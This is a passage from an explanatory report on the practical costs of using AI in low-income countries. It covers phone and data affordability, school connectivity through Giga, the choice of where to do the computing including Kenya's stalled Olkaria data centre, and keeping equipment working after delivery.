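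A school in rural Africa would probably pay more, because the Kyrgyz price is a few years old and comes from a middle-income country. The connection is also slow for a whole class. If 30 pupils share 4 megabits per second equally, each gets about 133 kilobits per second. At that speed, a text question would take 0.6 seconds to send and receive, a compressed photograph 18 seconds and a full-size one five minutes.

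Devices cost far more than the connection. In low- and middle-income countries, the median price of the cheapest internet-enabled phone was about $54 in 2024, according to the GSMA. If a phone lasts three years, it costs $1.50 a month, which is 30 times the connection's cost per pupil. Even if five pupils share each phone, the phones cost six times as much as the connection.

### What people pay, and what has lowered the cost

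A home connection is much harder to afford than a shared one because a single household pays the whole bill. In low-income countries, a basic fixed broadband plan with 5 gigabytes of data costs 29 percent of average monthly income, and a typical smartphone costs about 60 percent, according to the World Bank. In high-income countries, a typical smartphone costs about 4 percent of monthly income.

Mobile data takes a smaller share of income, which helps explain why most people in poorer countries go online by phone. The ITU reports that the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income in the least developed countries, a United Nations category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group. This is about three times the widely used affordability target of 2 percent.

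Average figures understate how hard it is for the poorest people to afford a phone. At the end of 2025, even the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76 percent of their monthly income, according to the GSMA. Semafor's *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa’s connectivity, report says* gives an earlier GSMA figure of 87 percent. Phones may have become more affordable since then, but new income data can also lower the figure. The GSMA cut its 2023 figure for all low- and middle-income countries from 17.9 percent of average monthly income to 16 percent, mainly because estimates of national income were revised.

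Governments can directly reduce the price of devices by cutting taxes on them. The World Bank reports that phone purchases in Kenya increased by more than 200 percent after the government removed the 16 percent value added tax on handsets. Removing a 16 percent tax lowers the final price by at most about 14 percent (16 ÷ 116), which is unlikely to have tripled sales by itself. When Kenya removed the tax in 2009, mobile use was already growing quickly and phones were already becoming cheaper.

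The GSMA wants governments to go further and remove all taxes and duties on phones that cost less than $100, which it believes could cut prices by up to 50 percent. A price can halve only where taxes and duties are as large as the price before tax. South Africa chose a narrower measure and removed a luxury duty on the cheapest handsets. Limiting the cut to cheap phones gives up less revenue than cutting tax on every phone, and more of the benefit goes to poorer buyers.

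Instalment plans help people who can afford a phone over time but not all at once. If a phone costs 76 percent of a month's income and a lender adds 30 percent in charges, a buyer who repays over 12 months would spend about 8 percent of their income each month. The World Bank estimates that access to such plans is worth as much to the average user in developing countries as a 3.4 to 6 percent rise in annual income. Lenders often lock the phone remotely if the buyer misses payments, so a farmer whose harvest is failing may lose access to AI advice when they need it.

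Competition has done much to lower the price of data. India gradually opened its telecoms market until foreign companies could fully own operators, and the World Bank says this increased competition and led to large new networks and a rapid rise in internet use. Where there are too few customers to support several networks, operators can share one. If three companies each lay fibre along the same 500-kilometre road at $10,000 a kilometre, they spend $15 million in total, while a shared line costs $5 million. But the owner of the only line can overcharge other operators, so a regulator needs to set fair terms for access.

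### How AI data centres are making phones more expensive

Phone prices are now rising because phones and AI data centres both need memory chips, and chipmakers cannot supply enough for both. Governments in low-income countries cannot control this shortage. The GSMA reports that memory prices more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose by another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Memory therefore cost at least 3.6 times as much as it had less than a year earlier.

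Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) reports that the research firm Omdia found memory accounted for 59 percent of component costs in phones that sold for less than $400 in early 2026. At that share, a further 50 percent rise in memory prices would increase component costs by about 30 percent. A manufacturer with thin profit margins has to raise the price, put in less memory or stop making the phone.

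The market researcher IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*), a total of 50 percent in two years. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 to ship worldwide in 2027, two thirds fewer than the 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

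The average price of a phone rises when cheap phones disappear from shops, even if no price changes, so a 50 percent rise in the average does not mean that every phone will cost 50 percent more. If half of all phones sold cost $100 and half cost $500, the average is $300. If the cheap ones fall to a quarter of sales, the average becomes $400. People who can afford only a $100 phone would still be worse off, because they would have more trouble finding one.

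Tax cuts and instalment plans will still help, but they may only slow the increase in prices. If a phone's price rises 28.7 percent and the government then removes a 16 percent value added tax, the buyer still pays about 11 percent more than before. Before the shortage, the GSMA hoped a $30 smartphone could make devices affordable for nearly 1.6 billion people who have coverage but do not use it. It no longer considers that price achievable.

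IDC does not expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, and Gangwar mentions other reports that it could last until 2029 or 2030. Until then, a health ministry could save money by repairing phones, buying refurbished ones and replacing batteries instead of whole devices. It should also be cautious about relying on AI models that run on the phone, because new cheap phones may have less memory than those they replace. Services that work by text message or voice call avoid most of this problem.

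### Giga and the cost of connecting schools

Nearly half of the world's six million schools have no internet connection, according to Horizons' *Funding Internet connections for schools*. In 2019, UNICEF (the United Nations children's agency) and the ITU started a programme called Giga, which aims to connect every school by 2030.

Giga starts by mapping schools, because many ministries do not have a complete list of where their schools are or which ones are online. It combines government records with machine learning, and by 2024 it had mapped schools in more than 136 countries. Ministries can then see which schools are near fibre, which could share a contract and which need a satellite link. Many schools also need electricity before they can be connected.

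Giga helps governments buy connections in bulk. Giga reports that prices fell by 60 percent in a Kenyan project that connects schools to the government's own fibre network. In Botswana, the government bought connections for schools, health centres and community councils together, and the cost per megabit per second fell by 93 percent.

An internet bill can fall by much less than the cost per megabit. Kyrgyzstan's cost per megabit fell from $25 to about $7, or 71 percent, but its monthly bill fell by only 43 percent because the schools also bought more speed. A ministry could greatly overestimate its savings if it expects its bill to fall by 93 percent because Botswana's cost per megabit did.

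The savings and school counts also need checking. UNICEF USA's *Giga Initiative* says Kyrgyzstan saves $200,000 a year and has connected 2,061 of 2,180 schools, but Education Above All puts the total number of schools at 2,080, so either 119 or 19 schools remain offline, depending on which total is right. If all 2,061 connected schools each saved $21.50 a month, the country would save about $530,000 a year, so the reported $200,000 suggests that the price cut applied to only some of them.

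Giga's share of the credit for these connections is also hard to determine. In Botswana, UNICEF and Giga provided advice and early funding to help connect just over 100 schools, while the government's programme reached 700. This help may have made the larger programme possible, or the government might have carried it out anyway.

A count of connected schools shows little about how many will still be online when the first contract ends. Outside funders can pay for installation and a year or two of service, but somebody then has to pay the monthly bill. Wells and O'Riordan, who worked for UNICEF and the ITU, argue that lasting connections depend on government commitment and new ways of raising money. Kyrgyzstan is in a fairly strong position because its education budget already includes connectivity, while a pilot that relies on a donor is much more fragile.

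Giga tries to reduce this risk through monitoring. I-M Magazine describes contracts under which each school's connection status appears on Giga's map in real time, so a ministry can see whether the connections it pays for are working. Giga says it has extended monitoring tools across 15,000 schools in Honduras. If a provider charges for a dead line, the ministry still has to withhold payment or send someone to repair it.

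UNICEF is testing Connectivity Credits in Kenya, Mexico, Malawi and South Africa. Internet providers earn credits for each verified school connection and can exchange them for financing, tax incentives or access to infrastructure. If providers earn credits only for installation, they have little reason to keep the connections working, so it would be safer to award credits for each month of working service.

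Rwanda plans to extend Giga from its 63 pilot schools to more than 1,700. *The Impact of the Giga Initiative on Education Outcomes in Rwanda* describes an outside evaluation that used teacher surveys and exam records from 96 schools in one district in 2024. To learn whether connections last, researchers would have to test the same schools' lines on an ordinary school day several years later. The best single measure would be the share of school hours with a usable connection, because a map of connected schools can include lines that work only at night.

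### Universal service funds and their unspent money

Many countries already have a universal service fund that could pay these monthly bills. These funds collect a levy from telecoms companies, usually a small percentage of their revenue, and spend it on services in places that are unprofitable to serve. Digital Watch's *Giga empowers communities in Asia and the Pacific through school connectivity* describes an ITU report that encourages governments in the region to use these funds to connect schools.

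Even a 1 percent levy would raise $5 million a year in a country whose operators earn $500 million. At the Kyrgyz price of $342 a year per school, that would cover the internet bills of about 14,600 schools, though not their computers, electricity or repairs.

Governments often collect the levy without spending it. India's fund, for example, built up an unspent balance of several billion dollars. A fund may not have enough staff to run tenders, or may have to wait for several ministries to agree on each project. A finance ministry may also prefer to leave the money unspent because a surplus in the fund makes the government's overall deficit look smaller. Operators may recover the levy through higher prices, so poor customers may pay for a programme that gives them nothing.

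Governments set up many of these funds mainly to extend telephone networks, and some still allow them to pay only for infrastructure. Those funds can build towers but cannot subsidise phones or pay a school's internet bill, even though far more people are in the usage gap than in the coverage gap. Letting funds pay for phones and internet bills would help, as long as they publish their balances, choose suppliers openly and pay only for service that works.

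### When the network goes down

Damage to undersea cables can cut a country's connection to the outside world even if it has good coverage and affordable data. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted internet service across West Africa, and repairs took weeks because a ship had to reach each break, lift the cable and splice it. In 2022, a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable, which stayed out of service for more than a month.

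A second cable can greatly reduce outages if its faults are independent of the first's. If each cable is out of service for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours, two independent cables would both be down for only 0.01 percent of the year, or less than an hour. That calculation can be too optimistic because one event can damage several cables, so two that land on different coasts are safer than four in the same canyon. In the West African case, the four cables ran close enough together for one event, probably an undersea landslide, to damage them all.

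When a cable breaks, the others also need enough spare capacity to carry its traffic. If a country uses 80 percent of the combined capacity of two equal cables and one breaks, the other can carry only 62.5 percent of normal traffic. Text questions may still get through while photographs and calls fail, so an AI tool that can switch to text will keep working for longer.

Governments have shut down the internet during elections, protests and school exams. A shutdown that applies to every provider can disable a clinic's backup connection as well as its main one.

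Most connection faults at a single site have ordinary causes, such as a dead generator or a road crew cutting a fibre cable. A clinic can keep a spare SIM card from a second mobile operator, but it should first check whether both operators use the same tower or fibre. If they do, one fault can disconnect both. A satellite terminal avoids this problem, but its monthly fee is hard to justify for a clinic that loses its connection for only an hour or two a month. That clinic may do better with an offline tool for urgent questions, a printed copy of the treatment guidelines and a phone number for the nearest doctor.

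## Deciding where the computing is done

Unless an AI tool runs entirely on the user's device, the user's questions go to a data centre, and a government or service provider has some choice about where that is. It can rent computing from a foreign cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, share a regional facility with neighbouring countries, or use a data centre in its own country.

| | Foreign cloud | Regional facility | National data centre |
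|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of use | Usually lowest, because customers around the world keep the machines busy | Moderate, if member countries use it enough | Low only if it is busy much of the time |
| Delay from distance, there and back | About 100 milliseconds over 10,000 kilometres of cable | About 40 milliseconds over 4,000 kilometres | A few milliseconds |
| Legal control of data | Foreign law may apply as well as domestic law | Depends on the agreement between members | Strongest, unless a foreign company runs the site |
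| Exposure to foreign decisions | The provider or its government can cut off service | The host country can cut off service | Chip-exporting countries can refuse to sell replacements |
| Foreign currency | Smaller bills every month | A share of the building costs, then fees | Large payments at the start and whenever chips need replacing |
| Skills | Staff who can manage software, accounts and security | The same, plus a shared team of engineers | The same, plus engineers for power, cooling and hardware day and night |

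Even the longest of these delays hardly matters for a typed question, but it adds up to two seconds in an app that sends 20 requests one after another.

Storing data within the country gives a government less control than it may expect if a foreign company runs the facility, because the company must still obey its home country's courts and export rules. The World Bank warns that relying on international providers can weaken a country's sovereignty even when the equipment is inside its borders.

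A government can also keep legal control of data that it stores abroad. Estonia has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a site with the rights of an ordinary embassy that holds backups of important records and digital services. Monaco and some Pacific island states have similar arrangements. A copy abroad can protect records from war as well as from floods and fires. Ukraine's government moved its core data to foreign clouds in the first days of the Russian invasion. Foreign sites can also be damaged, as large cloud facilities in the Gulf were by Iranian drones in March 2026, so keeping copies in two countries is safer than keeping one copy in either.

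### Why most countries can rent

Renting suits inference because each question is small and separate from the next. The same chip can answer a nurse in Malawi and then a shopkeeper in Peru, so the provider can keep it busy and charge each user only for the answers they receive. Suppose 5,000 nurses each ask 20 questions a day at a tenth of a cent per question. Their health service would pay $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, and could stop paying if the tool proved useless.

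A country does not need its own data centre to adopt AI. The World Bank considers the cloud the practical route for most firms. It expects only a smaller group of countries, those with mature digital economies and some AI companies of their own, to face a real decision about whether to build a data centre. Adapting a model can take many chips for days or weeks, but a developer can rent them for that time.

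Owning chips saves money only if people use them enough. Schindler and colleagues report that Cassava Technologies, an African company that runs fibre networks and data centres, has a $700 million deal with NVIDIA to install 12,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. That works out at about $58,000 per chip, including whatever else the deal covers. If each chip lasts five years, the less it is used in that time, the more each hour of use costs.

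| Share of hours in use | Cost per hour of use |
|---|---|
| 80% | $1.66 |
| 40% | $3.33 |
| 20% | $6.66 |
| 10% | $13.32 |

If a foreign cloud rents out a similar chip for $3 an hour, Cassava's chips would have to be busy about 44 percent of the time to match that price. Electricity for a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, would add only about 22 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

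Schindler and colleagues give the size of Cassava's deal but not how many chips are running or how many hours customers buy. The size of the deal shows how much computing Cassava plans to offer, which could be far more or less than its customers want. A government thinking of joining or copying the scheme should ask what share of chip-hours is sold each month and how much of that goes to customers paying full price.

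### The case for a national data centre and the case against

People who want computing done in their own country tend to worry less about price than about who can cut off access. A foreign provider can raise its fees, withdraw a model or close an account, and its government can order it to do so. Switching providers is hard once a tax office or hospital system depends on the current one. The World Bank warns that a company may offer AI free of charge, gather users' data, tie them to its platform and start charging later. A country with even a modest facility of its own could keep essential services running during a dispute and bargain harder because it would have an alternative.

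Researchers also have a strong claim. Schindler and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the computing power that research requires. A specialist in one of the rich G7 countries can test a change to a model every 30 minutes, while one in Africa may wait up to six days for a result, which gives talented people a good reason to emigrate. When they leave, their languages may lose their best chance of getting good models, since foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve a language with a million speakers.

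Opponents can reply that a data centre is an expensive way to achieve these aims. A government that borrows $100 million over ten years at 10 percent interest must repay about $16 million a year. If the chips need replacing after five years, it still owes about $62 million on the old ones. It also has to import the new ones, so a foreign government that could have cut off its cloud service can block its chip purchases instead. The data centre also needs a steady power supply, which factories and hospitals may lack. The World Bank says that data centres can push up the price of land and housing and compete with households and farms for water. It warns that a data centre could become "stranded infrastructure" where there are too few AI specialists and start-ups to use it, or no affordable energy to run it.

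The arguments for domestic computing mostly justify only a small amount of it. Essential public records need ordinary servers and a backup, which use far less power than AI chips. Researchers need quick access to chips, which can be in another country if the internet connection is good. For local languages, recordings and text are often scarcer than computing. In Malawi, a project backed by the World Bank increased the high-quality audio available in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of less than $10 an hour. The total, about $100,000, is less than the cost of two of Cassava's chips.

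### How much power African data centres might need

Data centres in sub-Saharan Africa have a capacity of about 0.4 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the world total, and mostly handle telecoms and ordinary cloud services. Schindler and colleagues calculate what would happen if the region hosted 0.5 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2035. Those centres would need about 14 gigawatts. The region's power plants had a total capacity of 137 gigawatts in 2023, so

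14 ÷ 137 = about 10 percent

Data centres that need a tenth of the region's generating capacity could use much more than a tenth of its electricity, because they run day and night and power plants do not always run at full capacity. If the region's plants average half their capacity, they supply about 69 gigawatts, and the data centres would need a fifth of that.

The scenario also assumes rapid growth worldwide. If 14 gigawatts is 0.5 percent of the total, the world would have 2,800 gigawatts of AI data centres, about four fifths of the world's average electricity use today. Schindler and colleagues get this figure by assuming that AI capacity keeps growing exponentially until 2035. They also quote the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres of all kinds will use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, which is a little over 100 gigawatts on average.

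The paper calls its scenario "moderate", which describes Africa's share but hardly the global total. If the world had 300 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2035, a 0.5 percent share would be 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1 percent of the region's 2023 capacity. A power ministry should plan for a range this wide and revise it as companies sign contracts. Even 1.5 gigawatts would be a serious problem if most of it were connected to one small grid.

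### When a data centre helps to build a power plant

Banks are reluctant to lend for a power plant if its customers are scattered and too poor to buy much electricity. A data centre is a single large customer that uses power around the clock, and it can sign a contract to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. Energy planners call this an anchor customer, because its payments can secure a loan for a plant that also serves other people.

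Suppose a 100-megawatt geothermal plant costs $400 million and its lenders need $50 million a year. A data centre agrees to buy 80 megawatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

80,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 = about $56 million a year

That contract alone covers the loan and leaves some money for running costs. The other 20 megawatts could supply about 290,000 homes that each use 50 kilowatt-hours a month, if somebody builds the lines to reach them.

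If the data centre instead buys 80 megawatts from a plant that already serves the grid, everyone else has 80 megawatts less, and the utility may have to burn expensive fuel to make up the difference. Schindler and colleagues point out that where governments hold down electricity prices, the extra cost may fall on the public budget. They say the outcome depends on how governments write the power contracts and the rules for extending the grid. The safest contract would let the data centre increase its demand only as new plants start running.

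Anchor customers can also leave. In October 2026, Microsoft reportedly pulled out as the anchor customer of a data centre in Essex, England, amid delays in connecting to the grid (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). A power plant with a 20-year loan therefore needs a customer that has signed up for 20 years or must pay a large penalty for leaving early.

### The geothermal data centre in Kenya

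Kenya hoped to attract a customer of this kind with its geothermal power. *Kenya gets $1bn digital support from Microsoft, G42* (Mungadze, 2024) reports that the Kenyan developer EcoCloud and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, signed a preliminary agreement in March 2024 for a geothermal data centre. Microsoft and G42 announced a much larger package that May, during Kenyan President William Ruto's visit to Washington. G42 would arrange an initial investment of $1 billion.

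The main project was a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that would run entirely on geothermal power and provide Microsoft's Azure cloud service to East Africa. G42 said the centre would open within 24 months of the final agreements. The package also included training, better internet connections and a language model in Swahili and English. In return, Kenya would encourage its public agencies to move their computing to the cloud. Data from other countries could be stored in Kenya but stay under those countries' laws, so neighbouring governments could have used the site much like a data embassy.

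The companies planned to start with 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt. The table compares both stages with Kenya's power supply, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* and a higher estimate of national capacity from Global Finance's *Kenya's Power Grid Limits Tech Growth*.

| | First stage (100 megawatts) | Full plan (1,000 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
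| Share of Olkaria's current output (950 megawatts) | 11% | 105% |
| Share of Kenya's record peak demand (2,444 megawatts) | 4% | 41% |
| Share of Kenya's generating capacity (3,000 to 3,840 megawatts) | About 3% | 26 to 33% |

Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Ruto told local leaders that switching on the data centre would mean shutting off power to half the country. This slightly exaggerates the demand from the full plan and greatly exaggerates the demand from the first stage. The initial $1 billion would not have paid for the full plan, since a gigawatt of capacity costs Microsoft more than $40 billion, judging by Tom's Hardware's reporting on the company's spending and construction worldwide.

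Ruto also had political reasons to blame the power supply. He used the data centre to argue for his plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects, and he hopes to win re-election in 2027.

Other accounts focus more on money. Unnamed officials told Semafor that Kenya's Treasury had not approved the project, and that by August 2025 it was clear the data centre would miss its May 2026 target. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and that the talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. G42 declined to comment to Semafor, and Microsoft did not immediately respond.

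These explanations are compatible. The data centre was supposed to be the dependable customer that made a power plant worth building, but it needed one too, and the companies wanted the Kenyan government to take that role. The government's reluctance may well have been sensible. If it had guaranteed $50 million a year and its agencies had used only $20 million worth of computing, taxpayers would have paid $30 million a year for idle machines.

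There is also a real shortage of power, at least for the later stages. Kamau reports in *Menengai geothermal plants deliver 70MW to Kenya's grid* that two new geothermal plants at Menengai have started supplying a total of 70 megawatts after nearly a decade of delays. That is slightly less than the first stage at Olkaria would need. Ruto wants to increase national capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030, which he thinks will require more than 1 trillion shillings (nearly $8 billion) of investment, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*.

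Reports disagree on whether the project has been abandoned. Jaiswal (2026) reports that John Tanui, the top civil servant at Kenya's information ministry, said in May that it "is not failed or withdrawn" and that the two sides were still discussing its size and power supply. The companies may decide to build something smaller. Global Finance calls the project abandoned, while Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it in August as suspended. Schindler and colleagues state in their IMF paper that the site already draws geothermal power, but this appears to be a mistake because Semafor had reported ten months earlier that construction had not begun.

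In September, Microsoft put a specialist in government relations in charge of East Africa, but Whitehead (2026) still called the data centre the company's most stalled African project in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. A month later, Microsoft reportedly told staff that it was closing its engineering operations in Nairobi (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). The 2024 plan had relied on developers there to mentor local start-ups. The closure may be unrelated to Olkaria, but it removes another part of the original package.

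Smaller projects in Kenya seem to be getting further. Oracle plans to offer cloud services from a Nairobi site run by iXAfrica, and discussed its progress with Tanui in November, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the mobile operator Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre outside Nairobi in 2025. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) reports that experts now favour smaller projects for the continent. Cassava's plan would also use relatively little power. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, its 12,000 chips would draw 18 megawatts across five countries, less than a fifth of what the first stage at Olkaria needed.

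Another developer, the Greek company Amaco Energy, proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa with its own off-grid power supply, as Whitehead's *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (2026) reports. By November the company had a local partner, and Beja's *Mombasa industrial park set for Sh90 billion power plant, AI project* put the cost at 90 billion shillings, or about $700 million. The lower figure may cover only part of the original proposal. A data centre with its own plant neither takes power from other customers nor improves their supply. Olkaria is a reason to wait for signed contracts and construction before counting any of this capacity.

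### Sharing and subsidising rented computing

Governments can make computing cheaper without building anything. The World Bank suggests that they negotiate bulk deals with cloud providers and share the discounted computing among public agencies, technology parks and research networks. Small users would get a lower price than they could alone.

Sharing also reduces waste, because few users need many chips all the time. Suppose ten universities each need eight chips for three days a month. If each buys its own, the 80 chips will be idle 90 percent of the time. If they agree on a timetable, they can share 16 chips, which will still be idle half the time. At Cassava's cost per chip, that would save about $3.7 million.

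A compute voucher is a credit that a start-up, small firm or researcher can spend with an approved provider. Singapore has a national scheme, and several Chinese cities give AI start-ups vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. At $3 an hour per chip, $140,000 would rent five chips for a year. A low-income country could offer much smaller vouchers. A $5,000 voucher would pay for eight chips for almost nine days, which should be enough to adapt a small model to a local language.

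If the government pays the provider directly, recipients do not need dollars or a foreign credit card. If a start-up fails, the government loses only the value of the voucher, not the cost of a building. But a developer who builds everything around one provider's software may be stuck with its prices when the voucher runs out. Vouchers should therefore be valid with several providers, and recipients should be able to take their data and models elsewhere. The World Bank recommends these subsidies only as a temporary measure.

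Neighbouring countries can pool their demand too, but they have to agree on rules for data. A provider can serve five countries from one facility if they accept common standards for privacy and for moving data, but it has to build five small ones if each country insists that health records stay within its borders. The African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN have drawn up frameworks for such standards. Countries in southern Africa may also be able to rent computing capacity in South Africa, where Microsoft plans to spend another $329 million on cloud services.

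A foreign provider can cut off a country that rents computing, so a government may still want a small facility of its own for essential services. Renting first would help it decide how large the facility should be. If its agencies, universities and voucher holders together use 100,000 chip-hours a year, about 26 chips would meet that demand and be in use 44 percent of the time. If it installed 1,000 chips, they would be idle about 99 percent of the time.

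## Providing training, maintenance and technical support

Wherever the data centre is, somebody has to keep the tool working at the clinic or school and help staff use it well. Buyers often plan for delivery and one training session, but most of the work comes after that.

### The work that begins after delivery

| Task | Who can do it | How often | Skills and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The supplier or a local technician | Once, then for each new device | Basic wiring and networking, with a visit to the site |
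| Connection to existing records | The company that runs the record system, with the tool's supplier | Once, then after each major software change | Programming, mostly from a distance |
| Staff training | An outside trainer, then an experienced colleague | Before launch, monthly at first, and for every new employee | Knowledge of the job as well as the tool, with some travel |
| Help line | People who speak the local language | All opening hours | A list of common faults, no travel |
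| Repairs and spare parts | A technician at a nearby hospital or workshop | After each breakdown, plus a check twice a year | Electronics, a vehicle and a stock of parts |
| Software and model updates | The supplier | Monthly, and whenever the model changes | Remote work, except for devices that are always offline |
| Checks for wrong answers | Experienced clinicians, teachers or farm advisers | Weekly at first, then monthly, and before every model change | Expert knowledge, no travel |
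| Fallback when the system is down | The site's own staff | A practice run every few months | Paper forms, printed guidelines and a phone number to call |

Training takes more than one session, partly because staff have to learn when to trust the tool. Obong'o and colleagues found that some clinicians at Penda Health, a clinic chain in Nairobi, feared at first that AI would replace them. One recalled more than three sessions before the launch, starting with physicians and then the IT team. Training also has to be repeated because staff leave. If a clinic replaces a quarter of its staff each year and never repeats the training, only 42 percent of its staff will have been trained after three years (0.75³).

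Travel largely determines how many technicians a district needs. Suppose 60 clinics have six devices each, and one device in five needs a repair visit each year. That makes 72 visits, which take 72 days at one a day. Two routine checks a year at every clinic add 60 days if the technician can reach two clinics a day. One technician working 220 days a year could do these 132 days of work, but the district would have no cover during their holidays. If bad roads double the time each visit takes, the same work takes 264 days and the district needs a second technician.

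Detecting a rise in wrong answers takes a larger sample than managers might expect. Suppose a model update doubles the share of wrong answers from 4 percent to 8 percent. A reviewer who reads 100 answers before the update and 100 after it would find about four mistakes and then about eight, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500 answers each time, the counts would be about 20 and 40, a difference much less likely to be chance. Reviewers can save time by testing every new model on a fixed set of difficult cases with agreed answers before staff see it.

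A fallback works only if staff can still do the job without the tool. Obong'o and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how clinicians perform when they lose a tool they rely on. Managers could switch the tool off for an occasional morning to check whether paper forms are available and whether staff remember how to use them.

### Why donated equipment so often stops working

For decades, hospitals have struggled with training, maintenance and technical support. Vinci and colleagues report that donors supply up to 70 percent of medical equipment in sub-Saharan Africa, and that only 10 to 30 percent of donated equipment comes into use. If donors supplied 70 percent of a hospital's equipment and only 30 percent of that came into use, 49 percent of all its equipment would be idle, even if the hospital used everything it bought itself.

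Researchers who have counted devices have found lower rates. Thapa, Yih and colleagues (2022) inspected 2,189 devices at 22 rural hospitals in Nepal for *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment*. *Need for Improvements in Medical Device Management in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* gives results from Honduras and Uganda. In Ethiopia, *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* covers the Amhara region, and *Availability and utilization of medical devices in Jimma zone hospitals, Southwest Ethiopia* covers the Jimma area.

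| Hospitals | Share of devices not working |
|---|---|
| Nepal, with a repair technician on site | 7% |
| Nepal, without one | 14% |
| Honduras, without trained engineers | About 20% |
| Ethiopia, Amhara region | About 26% |
| Ethiopia, Jimma area | 35% |
| Uganda | 37% |

These surveys include purchased equipment and may miss devices that nobody unpacked, so they do not disprove the estimate for donations. But a planner should not assume that most of a hospital's equipment will be broken. The rate also varies locally, from about 14 percent at one hospital in Amhara to 44 percent at another.

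Donated equipment is especially likely to fail because donors often choose it without finding out who will use and repair it. *How to improve regulatory practices for refurbished medical devices* attributes these failures to poorly planned acquisitions and a lack of user training and technical support. Vinci and colleagues add that many devices do not suit local conditions, such as unsteady voltage. In Uganda, 86 percent of the devices surveyed had no manual. Sometimes nobody is responsible for reporting faults. In *Ophthalmic equipment survey 2010*, 60 percent of eye units had no log of faulty equipment.

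Spare parts are the hardest problem to solve. Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa*, assessed repair workshops at hospitals in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania that were part of a programme to improve newborn care. Between 2020–21 and 2023, the typical workshop's share of the tools on a standard list rose from 14 to 62 percent. Even then, it had only about 15 percent of the parts it needed for specific devices. Depending on the country, 69 to 100 percent of hospitals named a lack of parts as the biggest barrier to repairs.

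Better workshops did not clearly lead to more working equipment. In the first survey, hospitals with better workshops had more working devices, but by 2023 this link had disappeared. Wainaina and colleagues did not measure how long repairs took, which might have helped explain the change.

The Nepalese study gives stronger reasons to employ a technician on site. At hospitals without one, 74 of the 140 broken devices needed only a simple repair, and some had been put in a storeroom with a minor fault. The technicians who fix such faults train for 48 weeks, far less time than an engineering degree takes. The researchers did not assign technicians at random, though. Hospitals with a technician were also more likely to have enough spare parts (36 percent, compared with 9 percent), which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

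Hospitals without a technician relied on a central team that came about every six months. Staff at one hospital reported a broken X-ray machine and the team promised to come within two or three days. Five months later, nobody had arrived. A simple formula shows how much such a delay matters:

share of time working = time between breakdowns ÷ (time between breakdowns + time to repair)

A machine that runs for 12 months between breakdowns and takes five months to repair works 71 percent of the time (12 ÷ 17). A sturdier machine that runs for 24 months between breakdowns, with the same repair time, works 83 percent of the time. If a technician can repair the original machine in three days, it works 99 percent of the time. A buyer may therefore gain more from quick repairs than from better equipment.

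AI tools have an advantage in maintenance because they often run on ordinary phones and tablets that a shop in the nearest town can repair. A donor can remove that advantage by sending ten different models of tablet that each need a different screen and battery.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Poorly lit photographs and slow uploads disrupted Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand, and it is hard to tell which kind of support would have helped. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a diagnosis, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and the tool was supposed to give a result in ten minutes.

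The study is good evidence that lighting and internet connections can disrupt a model that performs well in the laboratory. It had no comparison group, so it only suggests that practical help, such as darkening the room, coaching nurses with the camera or testing the connection before launch, would have fixed the problem. The fallback also needs attention, because clinics depended on nurses' judgment when the tool was unavailable, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs.

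Another Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting disease that threatened the patient's sight. Specialists reread every photograph as a safeguard. The system could evidently work well in a real screening programme, but the study does not show that it would be safe in a country without enough specialists to check its results.

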